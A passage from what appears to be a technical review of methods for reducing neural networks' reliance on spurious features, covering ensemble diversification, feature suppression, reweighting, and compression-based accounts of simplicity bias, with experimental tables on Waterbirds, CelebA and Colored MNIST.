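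The two-feature example has the same property. When 70% of the unlabeled inputs are crossed, colour and shape have a mutual information of 0.12 bits, while AND and OR have only 0.04. DivDis then prefers AND and OR, the wrong pair, unless the penalty on the mix of labels is strong enough. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so bird and background are independent. This mix is ideal for DivDis, so its score of 82.4% may be hard to match with unlabeled images collected in the ordinary way. To measure how often the features conflict in such a collection, one would need to know both features for a sample of the images.

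Benoit and colleagues also found that diversification alone is not enough for OOD generalization. One reason is that a penalty on predictions constrains only the models' outputs on the unlabeled examples. A large network could satisfy D-BAT's objective without learning shape, by classifying the training images by colour and separately learning to reverse its answer on images that look unfamiliar. Whether it does so depends on which solution is easier to find given its architecture, pretraining and optimizer. The method therefore still relies on a suitable *inductive bias*, meaning the learner's built-in preference among rules that fit the data.

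Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to promote diversity when it is easier to distinguish the unlabeled data from the training data than to learn another feature. Larger networks needed a smaller penalty, which the researchers attribute to such networks finding ways to disagree without using new features. For a two-dimensional problem, the researchers could create the unlabeled inputs by perturbing training examples until the models disagreed. This did not work for deep networks on images, because these networks are so sensitive to small perturbations that disagreement is easy to produce.

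Benoit and colleagues say that training more models does not solve these problems in practice. With the gradient penalty, the average of the best accuracies on the four collage blocks did rise, from 73.7% with 8 models to 78.5% with 96. But that method does not depend on unlabeled data, and choosing the best model by its test score tends to give a higher result when there are more models to choose from.

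### Finding disagreement within the training set

Collecting suitable unlabeled data is also an obstacle to using these methods at scale. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) instead identifies hard examples in the training set during training and encourages the models to disagree on them. This made diversification practical on ImageNet without any OOD images. The paper reports large benefits for OOD generalization, both when averaging the models' outputs and when averaging their weights into a single model.

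The approach suits training sets that contain exceptions to a shortcut, since those examples are likely to be hard. It is less useful when the spurious correlation is perfect. In the two-feature example, colour and shape agree on every training input, so if two models disagree on one of those inputs, at least one of them gets the label wrong. A better average on ImageNet does not show that the models rely on different features, since an ensemble can improve simply because its models make different errors.

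### Choosing among the models

As in the star-and-moon example, ordinary validation cannot show which model relies on the core feature. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method still requires outside information, but at selection rather than during training. They report the model with the highest test accuracy, which is the best result a perfect selection procedure could achieve.

They also checked that the best model had not done well on one test set by chance. They chose a model by its accuracy on PACS paintings, then tested it on detecting horses and people in photographs from another collection. Its area under the curve was 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best independently trained model.

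A small number of labels can be enough if the models differ sharply. DivDis ranks the unlabeled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, requests labels for the top few, and keeps the most accurate head. On images pairing a digit with a photograph, one label was sufficient. With randomly chosen inputs, Lee and colleagues proved that

m = 2·log(2N/δ)/Δ²

labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and 95% confidence, this is about 35 labels if their error rates differ by 50 percentage points, and nearly 900 if they differ by 10.

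The same labels could instead be used for training, as in Deep Feature Reweighting. On Waterbirds and CelebA without minority images, DivDis with four target labels did better than ordinary training or Deep Feature Reweighting with 128. Part of this advantage may come from the unlabeled target images, which only DivDis used.

A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. For the digit-and-photograph images, heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, which is enough if the person knows which part should determine the label. Heat maps would help less with two features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a digit.

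Averaging all the models avoids having to choose one but does not remove the shortcut. If one model follows colour and another follows shape with equal confidence, their average is undecided whenever colour and shape indicate different classes. Pagliardini and colleagues use this indecision as a warning that an input may be unfamiliar. They trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on images of unfamiliar objects. Ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 90%, whereas D-BAT ensembles usually gave theirs a probability below 70%. Accuracy on familiar classes was almost the same (91.2% with D-BAT and 92% without it).

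These methods also require choosing the strength of the diversity penalty, α. The best α in the D-BAT experiments ranged from 1 down to one millionth, and on the natural datasets the researchers chose it using labelled validation data from outside the training distribution. Tuning DivDis may depend less on such data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out training data also tended to have the highest worst-group accuracy on the target data, although choosing between the heads still required outside information.

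## Making a single network learn more features

After training a diverse set of models, someone must still choose among them. Other methods train a single network to use more of the predictive features. Most assume that the feature a network learns first, or most easily, is the spurious one. They either suppress that feature or use it to find the training examples on which it fails.

### Suppressing what is learned easily

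In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) erase features in a network's early layers that already predict the label. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's output, without changing the main network. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it to push its predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes. The main network trains as usual between these steps, but the erasing forces it to find features that the early layers do not supply. Attaching the auxiliary network higher up, or making it deeper, lets the method erase more complex features.

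Erasing the simple feature does not guarantee that the network learns the complex one. On images pairing a digit with a photograph, an ordinary network scored 100% when only the digit was informative and 58.1% when only the photograph was. With the sieve, it scored 48.9% and 62.4%. The network had stopped using the digit but had learned little more about the photograph, even though networks can classify such photographs well when trained on them alone. The sieve worked much better on coloured zeros and ones, whose shapes are easy to learn. Accuracy from shape alone rose from 57.0% to 99.5%.

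In both experiments, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings using validation images in which the simple feature was uninformative. When they made the complex feature uninformative instead, the same procedure produced networks that relied on the simple feature. The validation data therefore determine which feature the sieve removes. On CelebA, the sieve made gender harder to decode and hair colour easier to decode, though hair colour is plausibly the simpler of the two. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a modified sieve and, separately, a penalty on correlations between neurons.

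Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, suppress the simple feature through the network's predictions rather than its layers. They first train a deliberately simple model M_s, such as a linear classifier or a shallow convolutional network. They then train the full model M to minimize

average loss + λ·I(M; M_s | Y),

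where I is the mutual information between the two models' predictions among examples with the same label Y. Two accurate models must share information, because both predict the label. Conditioning on the label removes that part and leaves what they share for other reasons, such as both failing when the background is misleading. If both models followed the background in Waterbirds exactly, the penalty term would be 0.29 bits. If the full model followed the bird exactly, it would be zero.

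This method works only if the simple model picks up the spurious feature and not the core one. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this by training simple models to recognize each feature separately. Their experiment also tests whether spurious features are simpler than core ones, without looking at which the full network prefers.

| Dataset | Simple model | Accuracy on spurious feature | Accuracy on core feature |
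|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Linear | 100% | 86.6% |
| Waterbirds | Shallow convolutional | 78.4% | 60.4% |
| CelebA | Shallow convolutional | 88.3% | 84.3% |

The spurious feature is clearly easier in the first two datasets but only slightly easier in CelebA. The Waterbirds comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the backgrounds and the birds came from different image collections.

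They also proved a result for linear models with d core features and one spurious feature, all with Gaussian noise. Suppose the simple model may use only one feature and picks the spurious one. If the mutual information may not exceed ½·log(1 + c²), each core weight must be at least

σ_s/(c·√d·σ_c)

times as large as the spurious weight, where σ_s and σ_c are the noise levels of the spurious and core features. As c approaches zero, the spurious weight vanishes.

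On data with one linear feature and one slab feature, both perfectly predictive, the penalty led a small network to use both. Just Train Twice had no effect on this data because it relies on the mistakes of a first model, which made none. On Colored MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy with colour reversed from 16.4% to 68.9%. It lowered accuracy on data resembling the training set from 88.6% to 69.2%, as expected when a network stops using the more predictive feature.

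### Building a varied representation first

A method can keep the first feature and add others instead of suppressing it. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) describes a two-stage way to do this.

1. *Discovery.* They train an ordinary network and divide the training data into the examples it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. They then train a new network from scratch to minimize the loss on whichever group has the higher loss. A network that used only the first one's features would do badly on the second group, so the new network has to find others. Further rounds add the groups created by each new network.
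2. *Synthesis.* They train one network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a separate linear output layer for each. Its last hidden layer must then contain the features that every one of them used.

A new classifier trained on this representation can use any of the features, but which ones it uses still depends on how it is trained. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training of that classifier reached only 35.6% accuracy with colour reversed, because colour is still the more predictive feature in the training data. Six methods designed for distribution shift, including Invariant Risk Minimization and spectral decoupling, reached between 68.4% and 70.4% on the same frozen representation, compared with at most 54.0% from random starting weights.

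Some of these methods did almost as well after ordinary pretraining if it lasted the right number of epochs. Zhang and colleagues chose that number and the other settings by accuracy on the test set. The practical benefit of the richer representation may therefore be that the result depends less on how long pretraining lasts.

The method was also tested on Camelyon, where a network must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital not seen in training. The table gives test accuracy when the final training step is ordinary ERM.

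| Representation | Settings chosen on the training hospitals | Settings chosen on another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training throughout | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| Two rounds, then all layers trained | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| Two rounds, then only the last layer trained | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Three rounds, then only the last layer trained | 72.9% | 73.3% |

Adding features from the third round's network made the combined representation worse. That network scored only 61.8% by itself.

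Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had not produced rich enough features for this task, contrary to what Rosenfeld and colleagues claim. But the studies measured different things, because Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the last layer with labels from the test domain, while Zhang and colleagues used only data from the training hospitals. An ordinary network might contain the useful features even if the training hospitals' data are not enough to learn how to weight them.

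FeAT, proposed in Chen, Huang and colleagues' *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), also adds features in rounds. It learns new features from the examples that the current network gets wrong, and uses the examples that the network gets right to retain the old features.

### Changing the optimizer or the data

*Sharpness-aware minimization* is an optimizer that looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Springer and colleagues argued in 2024 that the method also balances features, because it suppresses the ones a network has already learned well.

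A small two-layer linear network illustrates one way this can happen. Let feature i have size a_i and its own pair of weights, u_i and v_i, so that the output margin is the sum of a_i·u_i·v_i. If the two weights in each pair start equal, ordinary gradient descent makes them grow at a relative rate proportional to a_i. Sharpness-aware minimization changes this to

a_i·(1 − ρ·a_i/N),

where N is the length of the margin's gradient. For features of size 3 and 1, with ρ/N = 0.1, the larger one grows 2.3 times as fast as the smaller instead of three times. The optimizer slows the larger feature whether it is core or spurious. In a single-layer linear model with the same two features, it would not change the balance at all.

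Also in 2024, Nguyen and colleagues imitated this effect by changing the training data. Early in training, they clustered the examples by the network's outputs to find those whose features it had already learned. They then upsampled the rest once and trained again. They aimed to improve accuracy on new data from the same distribution, and an improvement there does not show that the network relies less on spurious features.

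### Using early mistakes to find the minority

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should fall mainly on minority examples. Learning from Failure, from 2020, trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that emphasizes examples it already classifies confidently, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second gives each example the weight

ℓ₁/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂),

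where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two networks' losses on that example. Examples on which only the first network does badly therefore count most.

Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains an ordinary network, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network from scratch with more weight on them. If the first network follows a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, multiplying the weight of its mistakes by 19 makes the shortcut uninformative for the second network. SPARE, which Yu Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead identifies underrepresented groups early in training and upsamples them.

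Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition under which early losses reveal the minority. Let α be the majority's share of the data, and let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features. At the start of training, every example has the same weight in the gradient. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees on a share α of the examples and disagrees on the rest. The output margins therefore start to change at these rates:

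majority: ½·[β_c + β_s(2α − 1)],

minority: ½·[β_c − β_s(2α − 1)].

If β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, the minority's margin becomes negative and its loss rises, while the majority's loss falls. This requires the spurious feature to be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, and more than twice as strong at α = 0.75.

When the condition fails, the network classifies minority examples correctly from the start, so a method that looks only for misclassified examples would miss them. But their margin still grows more slowly than the majority's, so in this idealized model a method that ranks examples by loss could separate the two groups. In real data, the core feature is harder to recognize in some examples than in others, which would make that ranking less reliable.

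The proof covers the kernel regime, assumes that separate parts of the network process the two features, and applies only to an initial period of unspecified length. It also treats the strengths as given, so one cannot check the condition directly on photographs. Fazla and Hashemi provide more direct evidence. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found that its logits for the background alone levelled off much sooner than those for the bird alone.

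### Selecting a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi use this difference in speed to choose a small training set. Their first network trains briefly, and after each epoch they increase the relative weight of the examples with the lowest loss, so that it specializes in the shortcut. They then freeze it and train a second network f_c on the combined score

f_c(x) + log f_s(x),

where f_s(x) contains the first network's class probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the first network gives 95% probability to whichever class the shortcut indicates, which is right 95% of the time. Before the second network has learned anything, each majority example has a gradient weight of 0.05 and each minority example one of 0.95. Multiplied by the groups' shares of the data, these are equal, so the shortcut exerts no net pull on the second network and the core feature can still reduce the loss. If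 the first network is more confident than its accuracy justifies, the minority outweighs the majority, which pushes the second network to use the shortcut in reverse.

Each example receives two scores, one from each network, equal to its average loss over that network's training. The researchers use average loss because it takes less computation than measuring memorization, which would require retraining the network without each example in turn. The first score is meant to show how badly the spurious feature fits the example, and the second how difficult its core feature is. The researchers select the examples with a high first score, which are probably the minority, and usually fill the rest of the subset with examples of varied core difficulty. They then train an ordinary network on this subset.

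The table gives worst-group accuracy when the subset is 10% of the data. The subsets in the last column include as many minority examples as possible, identified from group labels, with any remaining places filled at random. MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. In this version of UrbanCars, the background is the only spurious feature.

| Dataset | Ordinary training on all data | 10% chosen by the two scores | 10% chosen with group labels |
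|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 56.6% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the label-based subsets are about half minority, and the two-score method does about as well as they do. Most of its gain there probably comes from balancing the groups, as in Sagawa and colleagues' subsampling experiment. On the coloured digits, minority examples make up only 5% of the label-based subset, so choosing the other examples carefully may matter more. But the label-based result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. For MetaShift, the label-based subset is a poor comparison because the minority is larger than the subset. The subset therefore contains only minority images, which reverses the spurious correlation.

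### When the easy feature is the core feature

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption that the first feature a network learns is spurious by changing the noise in Colored MNIST until shape was more predictive than colour. Predict then Interpolate, a method that looks for the second-easiest feature, had a test accuracy of 70.9% on the original dataset but only 51.0% on the changed one. On the changed dataset, ordinary training on their rich representation reached 71.7%, and the six methods for distribution shift reached between 71.9% and 84.0%. They place Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice in the same category as Predict then Interpolate, but did not run them.

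Just Train Twice could fail in the same way. Suppose the core feature is right on 90% of the training examples and the spurious feature on 80%, independently of each other for a given label. A first network that follows the core feature gets 10% of the examples wrong. Multiplying the weight of those examples by nine makes the core feature right on half the weighted data, which is no better than guessing. The spurious feature is still right on 80%, so the second network learns to follow it. If the core feature were always right, the first network would make no mistakes and the reweighting would do no harm.

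The mutual-information penalty can also suppress the core feature. Vasudeva and colleagues illustrate their method with one core and one spurious feature, both with means of ±5. The noise level is 1.5 for the core feature and 0.5 for the spurious one. Under squared error, the best one-feature model uses the spurious feature only if its mean has the right sign for more than about 98% of examples. At 95%, the model uses the core feature instead, and the penalty then discourages the full model from using that feature.

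These methods can help even when the spurious feature is not much simpler than the intended one, as on CelebA. A shallow network recognizes hair colour almost as well as gender, yet the mutual-information penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 75.3%. Vasudeva and colleagues call their method not very effective on this dataset, presumably because Just Train Twice reached 81.1%. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, gender can dominate early training even if it is no easier to recognize than hair colour, because blond men are so rare. The penalty also lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 84.5%, so part of the worst-group gain may come from predicting "blond" more often.

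Data with several shortcuts pose a different problem. In Fazla and Hashemi's extension to this case, an example's loss rises at first only if the shortcuts that contradict its label outweigh the core feature and the shortcuts that agree with the label combined. With two equally strong and equally predictive shortcuts, the loss never rises at first on an example where only one of them is misleading. If each shortcut is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of examples, and a method that looks for early mistakes could find at most those. Such a method may therefore do little to reduce the network's reliance on either shortcut.

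### Tuning and group labels

Most of these methods need no group labels during training, but researchers often use those labels to choose the settings, as Vasudeva and colleagues did for the following comparison of worst-group accuracy. Group DRO also uses the labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
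| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 84.3% | 75.3% | 71.5% | 74.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The advantage can disappear without those labels, as Lee and colleagues and Puli and colleagues both found for Just Train Twice on CelebA. The feature sieve also depended on the validation data. On Biased Activity Recognition, it reached 72.1% with settings chosen on images from the test set and 65.8% with settings chosen on held-out training images. Tiwari and Shenoy compare the second figure with 35.3% for ordinary training. Pretraining may explain much of that 30-point gap, because their network started from ImageNet weights, and ordinary training after self-supervised pretraining reached 60.9% in the same table. They also tuned the sieve on CelebA by accuracy averaged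 over groups, which requires gender labels for the validation images, although they write that they used no knowledge of the spurious attributes.

Baselines from different papers are also hard to compare. After ordinary training of a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in the table above, and 81.2% for Fazla and Hashemi, who gave the two classes equal weight. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet networks tend to misclassify, Tiwari and Shenoy report 24.9% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on nine broad ImageNet classes, while Vasudeva and colleagues report 32.6%. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the 2.9-point gain from the mutual-information penalty.

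Fazla and Hashemi took their training settings from earlier studies instead of tuning them. Many of the methods they compare against used group labels for validation, so those settings may indirectly reflect such labels. They copied most of the competing results on Waterbirds and the coloured digits from other papers. On MetaShift and UrbanCars, they report three runs of each method, which is a fairer comparison. Their method beat the next best by 5.6 points on UrbanCars and by 3.2 points on MetaShift. On MetaShift, both methods had standard deviations of about 2 points, so the ranking there is uncertain.

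## When a preference for simplicity improves generalization to new distributions

Most of the methods above assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. When the core feature is easier, simplicity bias protects a network from shortcuts. Suppose a network is trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It could identify each hospital from faint noise patterns left by its scanner and use the hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions, but that would not help at a new hospital. If the noise patterns are harder to learn than the signs of disease, a network that prefers simple features may never use them.

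Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, showed that the same bias can help or hurt depending on the strength of the spurious feature. They added one lit pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so the pixel and the shape both predicted the label perfectly. They compared SGD, which learns strong features first, with Muon, an optimizer that rescales its updates so a network learns strong and weak features at about the same rate. At first, SGD relied more on the shape and Muon more on the pixel, and SGD had the higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. With a brighter pixel, Muon did better.

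A single pixel is a simpler feature than a digit's shape but a weaker one, so a preference for strong features, rather than simple ones, helped here.

### Counting the bits

Which feature is favoured may also depend on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to someone sending the training labels to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can first send a predictive model, then use its predictions to shorten the message that conveys the labels. Apart from a constant cost per label that is the same for every model, the total number of bits is

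L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible model. With few examples, the description of the model dominates the cost. With many, the quality of its predictions does.

Suppose three models are available for data from several environments, such as hospitals. A spurious model takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.6 more bits per example than the best model to encode the labels, roughly the excess for a cue that is right 85% of the time when the best model is always right. A robust model takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per example. An environment-reading model takes 10,000 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. It uses small details to infer which environment an example comes from, then applies the correlations that hold there.

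| Training examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Environment-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 bits | 1,050 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 1,800 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 12,100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 90,000 | 54,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 120,100 | 21,000 | 10,000 |

A learner that minimizes total description length switches from the spurious model to the robust one at N = (1,000 − 100)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 1,800, and to the environment-reading model at N = (10,000 − 1,000)/(0.1 − 0) = 90,000. It uses the model that works in a new environment only between these two sizes, a range Marty and colleagues call the robustness window. Because the learner loses this robustness when given more data than the upper limit, they suggest that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes act as regularization.

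The window does not always exist. If the environment-reading model took only 1,100 bits, the learner would switch to it directly from the spurious model at about 1,670 examples and never use the robust one. And if a simple spurious feature predicted the label as well as the core feature did, as in the star-and-moon images, the spurious model would need fewer total bits than the robust one no matter how much data of the same kind one collected.

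Pretraining can move both ends of the window, because a pretrained network already contains part of the model's description. If pretraining shortened the robust model's description from 1,000 bits to 200, the first switch would come at 200 examples instead of 1,800. But if it also shortened the environment-reading model's description from 10,000 bits to 1,000, the window would close at 8,000 examples.

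The account is also compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks kept using a noisy linear feature when perfectly predictive slab features were available. The linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the 40,000 training examples, and each of those labels took about one bit to encode. Switching to the slabs would therefore have saved about 4,000 bits, which may be fewer than learning the slabs required. However, the networks also memorized most of the exceptions to the linear feature, which saves no bits because storing an arbitrary label takes at least as many bits as sending it. Trained networks are therefore not ideal compressors.

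### Prequential coding

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network. Marty and colleagues estimate its length with *prequential coding*, an idea that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Rissanen in 1978 and Dawid in 1984. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver start with the same images, the same untrained network and the same training procedure.
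2. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, this takes −log₂ p bits.
3. Both train their networks on that label. Their networks remain identical, so the sender can encode the second label using the new predictions, and so on.

At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without having received any of its weights. The message must therefore contain the information needed to build the model as well as the labels. To estimate the model's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the start:

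L ≈ Σ_i [log₂ p_final(y_i) − log₂ p_i(y_i)],

where p_i is the prediction of the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. If a network guesses a two-way label for the first 1,000 examples and predicts perfectly afterwards, its model cost is 1,000 bits. A simple model in this sense is one that the network learns from few examples.

Retraining after every label would take too much computation, so researchers retrain only after blocks of examples. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used this code to compress the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length. The network they used was 99.5% accurate on test images.

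Subtracting the code length of the labels is a heuristic, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls a similar estimate useful but not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justified the subtraction in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They proved that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of its trained weights, so the estimate can be too high. The proof may not apply to the experiments with noisy labels below, where early stopping can prevent a network from fitting every label.

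### Predicted and observed switching points

Marty and colleagues tested their account on a modified Colored MNIST. In the first experiment, shape always determined the label, while colour matched it in 75% of the images. Small fully connected networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many. Because colour was less predictive than shape, the networks' reliance on it is better evidence of a preference for simplicity than the original dataset provides.

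In the second experiment, shape matched the label in only 85% of the images. Each image also had a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels along its right edge. Each of the two environments had its own bank of 50 random watermarks, and the relation between colour and label in one environment was the reverse of that in the other. Neither colour nor the watermark predicted the label by itself, but together they determined it exactly. To use them, a network had to learn which environment each of the 100 watermarks belonged to. As the amount of data increased, reliance on shape rose, then fell as the networks started to use the watermarks.

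To predict when the networks would switch, the researchers trained a separate network for each competing solution, shuffling the other features in the training data so that only that solution could work. They estimated each solution's description length by prequential coding and its code length per label on held-out data. They tested the networks trained on all the features by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images, and found the training-set size at which shuffling one began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

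Across settings with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A high correlation alone would not show that the predictions were accurate, since predictions that were all twice too large would correlate perfectly. But the points also lay close to the line where prediction equals observation. As the account predicts, a larger bank of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, which contradicts both the text and the formula.)

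The predicted switch is abrupt, but real networks shifted gradually and used both features near the switching point. Marty and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their simplifying assumption that each candidate model uses a separate set of features. They acknowledge that a network may combine the many partly predictive features in natural data, in which case no single feature has to dominate. The estimates require so many training runs that the researchers tested only small networks and simple images.

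### New combinations of familiar attributes

Simplicity can also help when the test data combine familiar attributes in new ways. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained an image generator on pictures of circles that varied in background (light or dark), color (blue or red) and size (large or small). Training covered four of the eight combinations, and the generator produced accurate images of the other four.

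They then reduced the task to copying three numbers. A small network trained on the four familiar combinations also copied the numbers correctly on the four new ones. For comparison, they trained other networks to copy the familiar combinations but give wrong answers on the new ones. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights, so the solution that generalized was also the simplest by this measure.

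The training combinations made this likely. One was a baseline, and each of the others changed a single attribute, so no attribute could substitute for another. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background and the bird usually change together, so a model could use the background in place of the bird.

Ge and colleagues also proved a general result. They assume a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given an input does not. Several parameter settings β may minimize the expected training loss, and the true one must be the simplest of them under a chosen measure R, such as the sum of squared weights. Their estimator minimizes

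average training loss + λR(β).

If every competing model is more complex than the true model by at least Δ, the excess loss on the new distribution falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. One term of the bound on this loss is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples that term.

A second theorem allows other models to be almost as simple as the true one, provided their parameters are very close to the true parameters. If the difference in simplicity is Δ, the distance between the parameters may be at most Δ^τ, where τ is at least 9. The excess loss then falls as n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)), which is about n^(−0.93) for τ = 9. Both theorems require enough training data and a smooth, convex measure of simplicity. They also assume that any other local minimum of the expected training loss is worse than the best solutions by a fixed amount.

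These theorems show how much data is enough to find the core solution, assuming it is the simplest. If "water means waterbird" fits the training data and is simpler than the true rule, the same estimator favours it instead. The theorems also don't cover Colored MNIST, because its label noise makes the probability of a label for a given coloured digit change when the correlation between colour and label reverses.

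Ordinary networks do not satisfy the assumptions exactly either. Ge and colleagues note that their conditions rule out two different parameter settings that give identical predictions and are equally simple. Swapping two hidden units in a network produces such a pair, so the theorems do not directly cover even the small network in their own experiment. They expect that treating equivalent settings as one would solve the problem, but leave the proof to future work.

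Dragutinović and colleagues give another example where learning simple structure first helped. Their linear network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the same four items, and seven outputs. They trained it on only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs. SGD learned a shared representation that also worked for the other 35 pairs, while a simplified version of Muon fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the rest.

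### Tasks that need more complexity

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, adjusted the bias by learning a new activation function for each task. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop changed the function to lower the validation loss. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight paths between training examples.

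For image classification, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled a smoothed version of it that is already in common use. Learned functions helped more on three other kinds of task:

- **Regression.** When networks had to predict the class of an image as a number instead of choosing a category, learned functions clearly improved accuracy, and more complex networks were more accurate.
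- **Tables of data.** On 16 datasets, learned functions closed the gap between ordinary neural networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some it was low.
- **Algorithmic tasks.** On a modular addition task, networks with a learned function converged about ten times as fast as those with ReLU. A single function learned for 22 such tasks together raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

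All these tests used new data from the training distribution, so they show that simplicity can be harmful, but not how it affects performance under a shift. The experiment on shortcuts again paired digits with photographs, and ReLU networks relied on the digit alone. An activation function learned with validation images in which only the photograph was informative made the networks rely more on the photograph, but they remained less accurate than networks trained on informative photographs alone. With enough training, they returned to relying mainly on the simpler feature. As with diversification, choosing a suitable inductive bias required outside data.

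In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested larger networks on natural images. They fine-tuned CLIP models on CIFAR-10 with smoother activation functions, which increased the models' sensitivity to gradual changes across an image relative to their sensitivity to fine detail. They measure simplicity bias by the ratio of these two sensitivities. The table shows results for a ResNet-50. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets with the same classes, and the last column gives accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack.

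| Sensitivity ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 (ordinary ReLU) | 96.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 41.2% |
| 2.01 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 40.7% |
| 2.24 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 26.6% |

The stronger bias raised accuracy on both newer test sets but made the network much easier to attack. Accuracy fell from 15.6% to 3.6% even under an attack that does not use gradients, so the explanation is probably not just that a smoother network gives the attacker more useful gradients. The gain on CIFAR-10.1 came mostly from better general accuracy. Between the first and last rows, errors fell by 21% on that test set and by 17% on the original one.

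The results were less consistent on wildlife-camera photographs from new locations. A vision transformer scored about two points higher with either a stronger or a weaker simplicity bias, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. None of these tests controlled a spurious feature, so they do not show that the simplicity bias kept the networks from using one.

### Starvation as regularization

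Gradient starvation can help for a similar reason. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures, but does not test, that neglecting weaker features can prevent overfitting when the training and test data share the same dominant feature. In the earlier linear example, a feature one third as large as another supplied only a tenth of the output margin. If the smaller feature had matched the training labels by chance, its small contribution would have limited the errors it caused on test data.

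It also discusses the opposite case, a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Once a network learns to follow the arrows, training does not push it to learn chess. This does no harm while the arrows are present, but without them the network has no other way to find good moves.

### Checking the condition before deployment

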